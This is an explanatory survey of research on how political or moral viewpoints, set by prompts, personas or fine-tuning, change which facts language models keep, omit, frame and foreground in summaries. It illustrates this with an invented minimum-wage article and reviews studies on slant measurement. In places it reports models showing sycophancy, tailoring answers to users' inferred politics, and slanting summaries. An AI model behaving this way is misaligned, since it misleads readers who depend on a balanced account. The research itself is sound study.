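# How a political or moral viewpoint changes what language models keep, omit and emphasize in summaries

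## Summaries written from a political or moral viewpoint

Web browsers now offer millions of users news summaries written by language models, according to *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026). A model can write a summary from a political or moral viewpoint, for instance as a progressive, as a conservative, or as someone who puts fairness above other values. Researchers study how the viewpoint changes which facts the model keeps, how it words them, and whose statements it puts first.

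A viewpoint-conditioned summary is one that a model writes after being given a political or moral viewpoint. A default summary is one that the same model writes without an assigned viewpoint. Researchers compare the viewpoint-conditioned summary with a reference summary, which is meant to be neutral. They can use the default summary as the reference, but they may choose another text because a model with no assigned viewpoint may still lean to one side.

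*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tested which facts 13 models kept when they summarized the same documents in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words. The researchers wrote questions that a summary might answer, such as which illness a clinical trial treated, split each answer into small claims, and measured what share of the claims survived at each length. For clinical trials, the topic of the study and the illness usually survived even at ten words, while the study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly at 100 words or more. The models ranked information fairly consistently, but their rankings matched only weakly with the importance ratings of 18 human experts. Even a default summary therefore reflects a ranking of facts that its readers may not share.

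### Three ways to give a model a viewpoint

The simplest way to get a summary from a particular viewpoint is to name that viewpoint in the prompt. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the headline and text of a news article, three sample summaries showing left, center and right framing, and a line naming the perspective to write from. Each model wrote a faithful, a centrist, a left and a right summary of the article. Only the named perspective changed between versions, so the researchers could compare the four summaries directly.

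A persona is a description of who the model is supposed to be. Developers usually put it in the system prompt, which comes before the conversation and which users often never see. Saeed and Razniewski (2026) used personas this way in *LLMpedia*, where they had models write an encyclopedia from memory. On selected topics, they assigned a scientific-neutral, left-leaning or conservative persona. The persona stayed in place while the model planned an article's sections, wrote the prose, proposed links to other subjects and decided which of those subjects deserved their own articles. A persona can therefore affect choices that the instructions don't mention. Because the articles weren't based on a source text, they show less about what a model omits when it summarizes a document.

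A model assigned a viewpoint may not express it. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, tested seven models with 200,000 invented personas, most of them ordinary descriptions of a person's work, background and interests. Under each persona, the model answered the Political Compass Test, a fixed-choice questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social scale. When the researchers added an explicit right-authoritarian cue, all seven models moved in the intended direction. An explicit left-libertarian cue also worked on the largest models, but three of the four smallest moved the wrong way on the economic scale. A model whose questionnaire answers change will not necessarily write different summaries.

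There is some evidence that a persona changes how a model represents words internally, as well as the answers it gives. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) compared the numerical patterns that represent more than 9,000 common words inside a model under liberal and conservative personas with those under two neutral baselines. The patterns shifted along 33 scales of meaning, in directions that fit the assigned ideology.

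The remaining way to give a model a viewpoint is fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model itself, so the prompt needs no instruction or persona. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with answers that leaned right, leaned left or stayed balanced. The answers used dry academic prose and named no parties or politicians. The left- and right-trained models still shifted in matching directions on subjects missing from the training data, including criminal justice and the environment. When the researchers instead put five of the training examples into the original model's prompt, its answers shifted the same way, but less.

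That effect may partly reflect a greater willingness to go along with leading questions, not only a change of viewpoint. On 85 questions designed to draw out hard-right views, the original model scored 0.09 for extremity on a scale from 0 to 1, and the right-trained model scored 0.28. But on questions designed to draw out hard-left views, the score also rose, from 0.11 to 0.31. The experiment didn't involve summaries, but it shows that a company could train a model on one narrow subject and unintentionally give it a political lean that a reader could not find by inspecting the prompt.

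### Whose viewpoint it is

A summary of a political article can involve the viewpoints of the source's author, the model and the reader. This section covers the viewpoint the model writes from. The other two can produce similar text, so experiments need to distinguish all three.

Deas and McKeown (2024) studied authors' political viewpoints in *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*. They gave models a mixed set of about ten passages by left- and right-leaning commentators and asked for a separate summary of each side. One human-written summary in their data begins "The right argues" and goes on to blame Hollywood's troubles on leftist politics, which reports a right-wing opinion without adopting it. A conservative persona might state the same claim as fact, without attribution. In *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah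 (2025) developed a way to preserve an article's moral framing in its summary, so a model that neutralized the article would have failed at their task.

A model can adapt what it writes to the reader's viewpoint. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), a study of environmental attitudes in models, distinguishes prompts starting "You are a", which give the model a role such as chief financial officer or environmental campaigner, from prompts starting "I am a", which describe the user. A model that shifts toward the user's presumed opinions after the second kind of prompt is showing sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whoever is asking. The user does not have to state any political views. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT tailored its answers to political views it had inferred from information about the user.

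In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) varied the model's political persona independently of the user's political identity or previously stated opinion. The models wrote short commentaries on balanced news items, such as one in which stricter air-quality rules raised both investment in renewable energy and manufacturers' costs. In the five models that received personas, the persona strongly changed the model's initial stance but had a limited effect on how far the user's identity or opinion then moved it. A request such as "I'm a conservative, so write me a conservative summary" combines both influences, so a researcher could not tell from the result which one had shaped the summary.

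### An invented article and three summaries

A small made-up case helps to fix the remaining terms. Suppose a local newspaper publishes an article containing eight facts:

1. The city council voted 5 to 4 to raise the minimum wage from $15 to $18.
2. About 12,000 workers will get higher pay.
3. A city study expects 300 jobs to go.
4. A restaurant owner says she will cut hours.
5. A cleaner says the rise will cover her rent.
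6. The rise will phase in over two years.
7. Firms with fewer than ten staff are exempt.
8. The mayor will sign the measure.

A summary has room for four of them. The table gives a reference summary, one from a model with a left-wing viewpoint, and one from a model with a right-wing viewpoint.

| Summary | Text | Facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | The city council voted 5 to 4 to raise the minimum wage from $15 to $18. About 12,000 workers will get higher pay. A city study expects 300 jobs to go. The rise will phase in over two years. | 1, 2, 3, 6 |
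| Left-conditioned | The city council voted 5 to 4 to raise the minimum wage from $15 to $18. About 12,000 workers will get higher pay. A cleaner says the rise will cover her rent. The mayor will sign the measure. | 1, 2, 5, 8 |
| Right-conditioned | The city council voted 5 to 4 to raise the minimum wage from $15 to $18. A city study expects 300 jobs to go. A restaurant owner says she will cut hours. The mayor will sign the measure. | 1, 3, 4, 8 |

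Every sentence is true to the article, and each fact is worded the same wherever it appears. But the left-conditioned summary omits the expected job losses, and the right-conditioned one omits how many workers gain.

### Selection, omission, framing, foregrounding and slant

Selection means which facts from the source a summary keeps, and an omission is a fact it leaves out. Omissions are unavoidable, and most are innocent, such as the exemption for small firms, which all three summaries leave out. An omission counts as slant only if the viewpoint caused it. The viewpoint plausibly caused the left-conditioned summary to omit the job losses, since the reference summary includes them, but one comparison can't establish this. Models also vary from run to run, so a fact can be left out by chance. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* reports that when each model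 summarized the same document five times, agreement between runs on which claims to include was about 0.75 to 0.80, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Framing is the use of wording, order and causal or moral emphasis to favor one reading of the facts that a summary keeps. The term comes from the study of news and politics. In the standard definition, from *Framing*, the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ..." so as to promote a particular view of an issue. Salient here means noticeable, meaningful or easy to remember. A frame can define a problem, identify its cause, pass moral judgment and recommend a remedy, though a given text may do only some of these. Entman's example is American news coverage during the Cold War, which singled out foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned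 them as atheistic aggressors and favored US support for the other side. Entman holds that framing can be unconscious, so researchers can study it in language models without establishing what a model intended.

Entman's definition of framing includes selection, but for summaries it is more useful to separate selection from wording, because they call for different checks. Anyone can look up whether a fact from the article is missing, but deciding whether a phrase favors one side takes judgment. Wording can also matter when the facts stay the same. Entman recounts an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people, one with a certain outcome and the other a gamble. When told that the certain program would save 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When told that 400 people would die under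 it, which is the same outcome, 22 percent chose it.

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) uses the broader sense of framing, labeling a summary as framed if it pushes an interpretation through wording, emphasis or omission. In one example, the human-written summary reports a study finding that shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. The model's summary describes the country as "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products. It adds a judgment and omits both the study and the names of the animals, but a single label cannot separate these two kinds of change. Fu and colleagues separate them by counting loaded contrasts and one-sided hedging as framing bias, and presenting only one side's facts or arguments as selection bias.

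Framing and selection can still be hard to separate in practice. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares how two encyclopedias describe Ohio governor Mike DeWine's signing of a 2019 abortion ban. Wikipedia reports the signing neutrally. Grokipedia, whose articles are written by xAI's language model, begins its sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". A program that classifies political text estimated the probability that the author supports conservatives at almost zero for Wikipedia's sentence and almost one for Grokipedia's. The added phrase frames the signing as an act of conviction, but it also involves selection because it includes an extra fact about DeWine.

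Foregrounding a person, group or source means giving them more space, mentioning them earlier or quoting them directly. In the wage example, the cleaner is the only private individual in the left-conditioned summary, and the restaurant owner is the only one in the right-conditioned summary. Moving the cleaner's remark to the opening sentence would foreground her further without changing which facts the summary contains.

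Slant is a systematic difference in selection, framing or emphasis that follows a viewpoint. Harvard Magazine's *The Market for News* retells a hypothetical case, devised by the economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer, in which all three occur together. Unemployment rises from 6.1 to 6.3 percent. One newspaper runs the headline "Recession fears grow", a photograph of people queuing for benefits and an economist's criticism of the government. Another announces a turnaround, writes that the rate "inched up", and cites a Goldman Sachs strategist who expects good news for share prices.

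Newspaper slant can have causes other than the writer's own politics. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, analyze newspapers that slant stories toward what their readers already believe. *Media framing biases and political power*, a study of coverage of the 2008 US presidential campaign, traces slanted framing to events, cultural norms, journalists' working rules and politicians' efforts to manage the news. With a language model, researchers can rule out many of these other causes by keeping the article the same, changing only the viewpoint, and repeating the request many times over many articles. If the summaries consistently differ in the direction of the viewpoint, that difference is slant.

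A text can also be slanted without being inaccurate. Saeed and Razniewski found that personas changed the vocabulary of their encyclopedia articles on contested topics. But when they checked the articles against Wikipedia, factual precision (the share of checkable claims that were correct) differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between any two personas given to the same model on the same topic. All three summaries of the wage article would likewise pass a check for false statements.

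## Which facts are kept and which are left out

Researchers studied the selection of facts in newspapers before they studied it in language models. *In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) divides bias in news reports into two kinds. Lexical bias comes from wording, as when Fox News wrote that Paul Ryan "stood his ground against a barrage of Biden grins". An editor can usually remove it by changing the words. Informational bias comes from the journalist's choice to include tangential, speculative or background information that sways readers' opinion of someone in the news.

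One of their examples is a Fox News report on Democratic presidential candidates who demanded the release of the Mueller report, the findings of an investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. The article added that several candidates had used petitions to gather new supporters and their email addresses. That detail would be harmless in an article about campaign methods, but here it suggests that the candidates were exploiting the affair.

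The BASIL dataset contains 300 articles, in which Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post each covered the same 100 events. Annotators who did not know which outlet had published an article marked 1,727 biased passages. In 72.3 percent of these, the bias came from the information included rather than the wording. The dataset's creators suggest that journalists try to avoid biased language but still let informational bias in, deliberately or through carelessness. This method cannot detect omissions, which matter in summaries, because annotators can mark only what a text contains. To find an omission, a researcher has to compare the text with its source or with another account of the same event.

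### When an omission is slanted

A method that penalizes every missing fact will mark down good summaries. *Focus On Facts* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to score how closely two texts agree in their facts. Human experts gave a summary about Chelsea football club and the player Yoshinori Muto the top score for consistency with its article. The model scored the similarity of the summary and the article at only 0.45, because the article contained details that the summary left out. The base model, without the extra training in factual detail, scored it at 0.91.

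An omission is slanted if the source contains the fact, the fact matters to the story, and whether the model keeps it depends on the viewpoint.

The test covers only facts in the source, so it does not detect what the journalist left out. If the wage article had never mentioned the city study, a faithful summary would also leave out the expected job losses, whichever viewpoint the model wrote from. Without this limit, a researcher would have no finite list of facts to check, since a model could in principle add anything it had learned in training.

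Whether a fact matters is harder to settle, because people with different politics disagree about it. A conservative may sincerely think that 300 lost jobs matter more than one cleaner's rent, and a researcher who decides the question alone may build their own politics into the test. The BASIL annotators sometimes marked a policy they opposed as bias against the politician who supported it, and they disagreed about which details were relevant background. Before discussion, the overlap between two annotators' informational passages scored only 0.34, where 1 would be complete agreement. They settled disputes by checking the other outlets' articles and treating a detail as probably relevant if another outlet had also reported it. This rule relies less on one person's judgment, but it could wrongly dismiss an important fact that only one outlet had uncovered.

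Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, instead counted a fact as material if it could plausibly affect the recipient's decision. By that rule, both the job losses and the number of workers who gain would be material to a voter in the city. Either rule works as long as researchers choose it before they read the summaries and apply it equally to both sides.

Showing that the viewpoint caused an omission is also difficult, because lack of space could explain almost any single one. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim et al., 2026) makes a similar point about political bias in chatbots' answers, where each instance is defensible on its own and the pattern becomes visible only across many answers. The evidence therefore has to be a difference in rates. Suppose a model summarizes the wage article ten times from a left-wing viewpoint and ten times from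 a right-wing one, all at the same length, and keeps the job losses in three of the left-wing summaries and nine of the right-wing ones. That difference would be good evidence that the viewpoint affects whether the model keeps this fact.

Some omissions have causes other than an assigned viewpoint. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) reports that models left speakers out of debate summaries partly because of when they spoke and which language they used. Those influences would be present whether the assigned viewpoint was left or right. The study also found that Claude models, in particular, covered left-of-centre parties more fully than other parties. Such a lean could also affect both the left and right summaries, so comparing them measures the effect of the assigned viewpoint, not the model's default slant.

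### The wage example in numbers

In the wage article, two facts favor the rise: 12,000 workers will get higher pay (fact 2), and a cleaner will be able to cover her rent (fact 5). Two count against it: the expected loss of 300 jobs (fact 3) and the restaurant owner's plan to cut hours (fact 4). The other four favor neither side.

Coverage is the share of the reference summary's facts that another summary contains. Fact balance is the number of facts favoring the rise minus the number against it, divided by the total of both.

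| Summary | Facts kept | Coverage | Fact balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 4/4 | (1 − 1) / (1 + 1) = 0 |
| Left-conditioned | 1, 2, 5, 8 | 2/4 | (2 − 0) / (2 + 0) = +1 |
| Right-conditioned | 1, 3, 4, 8 | 2/4 | (0 − 2) / (0 + 2) = −1 |

The two conditioned summaries have the same coverage, although one contains only good news about the rise and the other only bad. Coverage measures how much of the reference a summary leaves out, but not which side the omissions help. Both conditioned summaries leave out the two-year phase-in, so that omission does not depend on whether the viewpoint was left or right.

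The two conditioned summaries each include four of the eight facts and share two of them, the council vote and the mayor's signature. Two random selections of four facts would also share two on average (4 × 4 / 8 = 2), so this overlap is not evidence that the viewpoints made the summaries diverge. Each conditioned summary also includes two of the reference summary's four facts, which is again the average for a random selection.

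Fact balance is more informative, but one article is not enough evidence because chance could produce the same result. There are 70 ways to choose four facts from eight. Of these, 14 give a balance of +1 and 14 give −1, so a random draw has a one in five chance of each. If both summaries chose their facts at random, the left summary would have a balance of +1 and the right summary −1 about once in 25 attempts. Across 100 articles like this one, chance would produce about four such pairs.

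Fact balance can also mislead when the source has more facts on one side. If an article has six facts in favor of a policy and two against, a summary that keeps half of each contains three in favor and one against. Its fact balance is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = +0.5, even though the model treated both sides alike. Giannouris and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the share of unfavorable facts kept from the share of favorable facts kept, which in this example gives 3/6 − 1/2 = 0.

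### How much selection varies by chance

Almost any summary of the wage article would include the council vote, but chance has more influence on whether a model includes facts of middling importance. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* found that a model's repeated summaries were slightly less consistent in which claims they included as the summaries got longer. The paper suggests a possible reason, which is that once the most important information is in, a model has more freedom over what to add from the rest. The cleaner's remark and the restaurant owner's plan are facts of this kind, and they also give the two wage summaries their political direction.

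This variation can be larger than the political difference a researcher is looking for. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) paired each question with three news articles on the same issue, from a left-leaning, a center and a right-leaning outlet. They first used a language model to answer each question from each article separately, and split those answers into about 71,400 atomic facts. They labeled about 5,200 of these as biased, meaning that only one side's answer contained the fact and that including it might sway readers. Then they gave models with no assigned viewpoint the question and all three articles, and checked which of the facts appeared in the answer.

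All four models compared reproduced a larger share of the biased facts from right-leaning articles than from center ones, but the gap was only 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, and the margin of error for each model included zero. When the researchers repeated 100 of the questions with three models, the share of biased facts reproduced from a given side varied by up to 7 percentage points between runs. The share of unbiased facts in the answers varied by at most 2.1 points. Measures of slant may be noisier because they rest on far fewer facts, so an experiment on slant needs more repetitions than one that only measures coverage.

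Length can also distort measures of bias. Lai and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model, to prefer answers with less of this bias. Biased facts fell from 7.9 to 2.6 percent of the facts in its answers, but the answers also contained only 22.8 percent of the available unbiased facts, down from 44.7 percent. The share of biased facts that the model reproduced did not fall for any of the three sides. The researchers conclude that bias fell mainly because the model included far fewer facts overall. Because a viewpoint can change length too, a fair comparison should hold length constant or at least report it.

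### The C-SPAN study

In *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues (2026) tested how partisan prompts affect summaries of political speech. They transcribed 100 videos of congressional floor proceedings from the archive of C-SPAN, an American public-affairs broadcaster. Five models with no more than 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) then summarized each transcript in 100 words, less than a tenth of the average transcript's length of 1,147 words.

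The researchers gave each model a neutral, a liberal and a conservative prompt. To induce bias, they included phrases such as "systemic oppression" and "marginalized communities" in the liberal prompt, and "traditional American values" and "government oversight" in the conservative one.

A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, then scored the summaries from 1 to 5 on four scales. Information coverage measures whether a summary captures the main topics and facts, and factual alignment measures whether it adds no details that are not in the transcript. Argumentative coherence measures logical flow and readability, and political neutrality measures whether the summary endorses a partisan view.

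All five models became less neutral with the partisan prompts. Their average neutrality scores ranged from 3.64 to 4.66 with the neutral prompt and from 1.20 to 2.46 with the partisan ones. The researchers report scores on all four scales for one of the five, Llama-3-8B, and for a much larger model from the same family, Llama-3.1-70B.

| Model | Prompt | Information coverage | Factual alignment | Coherence | Neutrality |
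|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Neutral | 4.01 | 4.87 | 4.01 | 4.66 |
| Llama-3-8B | Liberal | 2.06 | 1.93 | 1.83 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | Conservative | 2.12 | 1.87 | 1.91 | 1.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Neutral | 4.00 | 4.90 | 4.10 | 4.40 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Liberal | 2.70 | 2.70 | 2.70 | 1.30 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Conservative | 2.90 | 2.20 | 2.70 | 2.00 |

If the information coverage scores are taken at face value, a partisan prompt made the smaller model leave out much of what mattered in the debate. The larger model's score also fell, but by less. It lost 1.30 points under the liberal prompt and 1.10 under the conservative prompt, compared with 1.95 and 1.89 for the smaller model. Panchagnula and colleagues conclude that the two models perform similarly and that a larger model is no safeguard, but these figures support a weaker claim.

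The scores don't show which facts the summaries left out. Llama-3-8B's information coverage score was almost the same under the liberal and conservative prompts. Two summaries can get similar scores whether they drop opposite facts, as in the wage example, or the same ones.

Another reason for caution is that the judge may have marked summaries down for partisanship on every scale. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a rater's impression of one quality affects their scores for others. A partisan summary can be perfectly readable, yet coherence fell along with everything else. The smaller model's coherence score dropped from 4.01 to 1.83 under the liberal prompt. The larger model's dropped from 4.10 to 2.70, even though the researchers describe its tone as more polished.

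Other research makes this plausible but does not prove it. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that judge models confuse criteria, which makes their scores less reliable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had its judges assess one criterion at a time to avoid such effects. However, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found no credible evidence that judge models are more prone to halo effects than trained human raters, though it describes the question as unresolved.

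Some of the decline is probably real. A model that uses part of its 100 words on systemic oppression has less room for what the speakers discussed, and it may attribute ideas to them that they never expressed. That would lower information coverage and factual alignment, but it would not explain the drop in coherence as well. The study included no human ratings to check the judge against. The study is reasonable evidence that heavily partisan prompts make summaries of these debates worse, but the size of the drop in information coverage does not reliably show how many facts the models left out.

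### Experiments that match individual facts

A more direct test would be to list the atomic facts in a source and check which ones remain in summaries written from each viewpoint. Experiments that do this with political viewpoints are hard to find.

Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral*, had four models write pro-Democratic, pro-Republican and default summaries of 20,344 news articles on subjects such as abortion and immigration. These summaries could be used to study which facts each version keeps, but the researchers compared only their vocabulary and how easily a program could tell them apart. In the immigration summaries, "reform" and "comprehensive" were more common in the pro-Democratic versions, and "security" and "fence" in the pro-Republican ones. A word count cannot show whether "fence" appears because the model kept a fact about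 a border fence that the other summary dropped, or because it added a Republican talking point that the article never mentioned.

*"TL;DR:" Out-of-Context Adversarial Text Summarization and Hashtag Recommendation* (2021) describes a program that builds summaries from an article's own sentences, which it can select but not reword. The researchers trained it on text from the left-leaning site Vox and the right-leaning site Breitbart. In one case, where the news was bad for the Republican Party, the conservative version seemed to favor unemotional sentences that conveyed the facts with little commentary. This shows that selection alone can produce slant. Today's models usually write summaries in their own words, so the result doesn't show how much of their slant comes from selection.

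*Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) is the closest test of fact selection in the kind of summaries current models write. The researchers had two models, OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, summarize 200 rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. In criminal cases, the models wrote as a judge, a prosecutor, a defense attorney or with no role. The researchers told the models to present arguments and facts that supported the client when writing as a defense attorney, and to be impartial when writing as a judge. Two other models then extracted and labeled the facts in each ruling and checked which ones the summaries included. Like Giannouris and colleagues, the researchers subtracted the share of unfavorable facts kept from the share of favorable facts kept.

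Assigning the model a legal role made little difference to which facts its summaries kept. When GPT-4o did the labeling and checking, the defense attorney's summaries kept facts favorable to the defense at a rate 1.2 percentage points higher than unfavorable ones, compared with 0.1 points for the prosecutor's. When a DeepSeek model did this work, the gaps were 4.1 and 1.9 points. Summaries written with no assigned role favored the defense more than either, with gaps of 4.7 points under GPT-4o and 4.8 under DeepSeek. These differences are small compared with the standard deviations, which ranged from 1.3 to 8.2 points for the four criminal-law roles.

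Human readers saw a much clearer difference than the fact counts showed. Three annotators with Swiss legal training read summaries of ten of the cases, half of them criminal. They judged all of the defense attorney's summaries favorable to the defense, but said the same of fewer than a fifth of the prosecutor's summaries by o1. Ten cases are too few for the exact shares to mean much, but the contrast with the fact counts still needs an explanation.

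Part of it may come from the court's reasoning. Cho and colleagues ran the same check on legal arguments and found a gap of about 7 points between the defense attorney and the prosecutor with either checking model. Wording probably matters too. A yes-or-no check counts a damaging fact as present even if the summary mentions it only to dismiss it, and a prompt to refute likely counterarguments would encourage such mentions.

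Cho and colleagues also had o1 write three summaries for every role and case, and asked another model to score each one for bias based on what it left out. The scores did not differ significantly between repetitions. This suggests that the average amount of bias was stable, but it does not show that o1 selected the same facts each time, because two summaries can omit different facts and receive the same score.

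In JANUS, the viewpoint comes from an institution's goal rather than from politics. Giannouris and colleagues wrote 160 scenarios in which someone faces a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, with three facts in favor and three against. Twelve model configurations summarized the facts once neutrally and once on behalf of an institution that wanted, for example, to increase sales. The models kept almost all the facts, and the share of unfavorable facts they included fell only from 99.60 percent with the neutral prompt to 98.52 percent with the institutional one.

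However, the models had only six short facts to report, so they had little need to leave any out. By contrast, the wage summaries have room for only half of the article's facts, and the C-SPAN summaries had to compress more than a thousand words into 100. JANUS therefore shows that a goal rarely makes models suppress unfavorable facts when there is space for them, but not what they would drop under a tight word limit. Even when they kept nearly all the facts, the models tended to put the favorable ones earlier and describe the evidence in terms that suited the institution.

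## How the same facts are framed

Two summaries can keep the same facts and still favor opposite sides. The table below gives two versions of each of the four sentences in the reference summary of the wage article, one in words that favor the rise and one in words that count against it. Each pair illustrates one of the four things that Entman says a frame can do.

| What the frame does | Wording that favors the rise | Wording that counts against it |
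|---|---|---|
| Passes moral judgment | The city council finally voted, 5 to 4, to raise the minimum wage from $15 to $18. | The city council forced through a rise in the minimum wage from $15 to $18, by 5 votes to 4. |
| Defines the problem | About 12,000 workers will get higher pay. | Employers must raise pay for about 12,000 workers. |
| Identifies a cause | Employers will cut 300 jobs, a city study expects. | The rise will destroy 300 jobs, a city study expects. |
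| Suggests a remedy | Workers must wait two years for the full rise. | Firms get only two years to adjust to the full rise. |

"Finally" implies that the council should have acted sooner, while "forced through" implies that it overrode fair objections. The sentences about the 12,000 workers describe the same payments, but one presents low pay as the problem and the other the cost to employers. One sentence about jobs blames the employers, and the other blames the policy. The last row makes no outright recommendation, but "must wait" suggests that the rise should come faster and "only two years" that it should come more slowly.

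Each column forms a complete summary containing facts 1, 2, 3 and 6. Both summaries therefore have full coverage (4/4) and a fact balance of 0, the same as the reference summary, so neither measure detects the slant.

Some rewordings also change the facts a little. The article reports only that a city study predicts 300 jobs will be lost. Some might be lost because firms close, and "employers will cut" does not quite describe that. "The rise will destroy" adds a cause that the article's sentence leaves out. One way to check for such changes is to ask whether one version could be true while the other was false. This is possible for the two sentences about jobs, but not for the two about the 12,000 workers.

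In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models the same policy questions using different political terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". They note that such terms need not mean exactly the same thing. Swapping the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 percent of question pairs for models with downloadable weights and 4.2 percent for closed models. The study tested answers to questions rather than summaries, but the results suggest that a source article's vocabulary could influence a model even when no one has assigned it a viewpoint.

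Framing affects readers more when they have nothing to compare it with. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Chinese news, found that the framing of headlines changed how severe and how misleading four families of models judged the news to be. The bias in the severity judgments fell substantially when the models also had the body of the article. People who read a summary instead of the article, like models that have only the headline, have no full text to compare the framing with.

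### When order suggests a cause

In the right-conditioned summary of the wage article, fact 4 comes directly after fact 3: "A city study expects 300 jobs to go. A restaurant owner says she will cut hours." Many readers will conclude that the owner is cutting hours because of the wage rise, and that she is an example of the predicted job losses. Neither claim is in the summary, and cutting hours is not the same as cutting jobs. If the cleaner's remark about her rent came between the two sentences, the owner and the cleaner would look more like two people with different reactions to the vote.

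In this case, keeping fact 4 is selection, and putting it after fact 3 is framing, because a writer can change the order without changing which facts the summary contains. To find out which matters more, a researcher could move the owner's remark to the end, after the mayor's signature, and ask a new group of readers why the owner is cutting hours. The order was partly responsible if fewer of them blame the wage rise, but if just as many do, including the two facts was enough.

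The wage article also lists fact 4 right after fact 3, so a model that follows the article's order will pair them whatever its viewpoint. To show that a viewpoint caused the pairing, a researcher would take only the summaries that contain both facts and check whether the facts appear side by side more often under a right-wing prompt than under a left-wing one.

In Xia and colleagues' audit of browser summaries, one news article opened by reporting that a fire was under control and then said where it had started. The summaries followed chronological order and began with the outbreak. The judge model detected fear in the summaries but not in the article. None of the browsers had an assigned viewpoint, so a change of order can alter a text's tone without any political cause.

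That case was exceptional. More often, fear increased because a summary condensed a threat or criticism and weakened the hedging around it. An MSNBC article about promised "DOGE dividend checks" had 20 paragraphs of context, quotations from both sides and arithmetic. The summaries opened with the statement that the payments would almost certainly never happen. Here too, the wording became blunter partly because the summaries left out the facts that had softened it.

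### Framing without an assigned viewpoint

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measured how often models change the framing of a text when nobody asks them to. They had four models summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from CNN and NPR. GPT-4o-mini labeled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted a framing change whenever a summary's label differed from its source's.

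For the product reviews, three of the models changed the label (positive, neutral or negative) in 14.5 to 16 percent of summaries, and the fourth, Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini, changed it in 34.5 percent. For the news interviews, the range was 21.9 to 26.2 percent. Most of the changes in the interviews were between negative and neutral, with 8.9 to 13.1 percent of summaries moving from negative to neutral and 7.3 to 8.6 percent from neutral to negative. Hardly any switched between positive and negative.

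Labeling errors could account for part of these rates. If a labeler got one text in ten wrong at random, the labels of a source and its summary would differ in about 18 percent of cases even if no summary had changed the tone. This calculation probably overstates the problem, because a source and its summary resemble each other and a labeler would tend to make the same mistake on both.

The measure also mixes framing with selection. In one example, a reviewer calls a Samsung tablet fun, fast and light, lists its faults and decides to return it. GPT-4o-mini labeled the review neutral but labeled GPT-3.5-turbo's summary of it negative. The summary left out the praise for the tablet's speed and weight and kept most of the complaints. A summary can also become more negative without favoring the left or the right, so a change in sentiment is not necessarily a change in political slant. The study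 tested old models, so it is better evidence that unprompted changes occur than of how often they occur now.

In a more recent audit, Xia and colleagues directly measured political slant in summaries that three browsers produced in February and March 2026. When an article was neutral, 94.7 percent of the summaries were neutral too. Summaries were less slanted than the source in 28.3 percent of cases for left-leaning articles and 33.3 percent for right-leaning ones. The browsers mostly preserved or reduced the source's slant and seldom added any.

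The summaries softened a favorable stance toward Republicans in 41.2 percent of the articles that had one, but a hostile stance toward Republicans in only 22.6 percent. For Democrats the figures were nearly equal, at 34.9 and 33.3 percent. After reading a small sample, the researchers concluded that the source articles explain at least part of the difference between the parties. Praise often lies in tone and one-sided quotation, which a summary easily loses. Hostile articles about Republicans tended to consist entirely of criticism, which an accurate summary has to report.

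Microsoft's Edge browser may have added its own political lean. It softened 53 percent of right-leaning articles and 34 percent of left-leaning ones, while the other two browsers treated the sides about equally. In one case, Perplexity's Comet browser said an article argues that it is misleading to blame Donald Trump. Edge said the same article discusses whether Trump is responsible and argues that a critic oversimplifies key facts. Both summaries report the article's argument, but Edge's wording is milder. If a browser softens one side's articles more often, its summaries will lean overall, even though each one is milder than its source.

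### How well models write to a requested side

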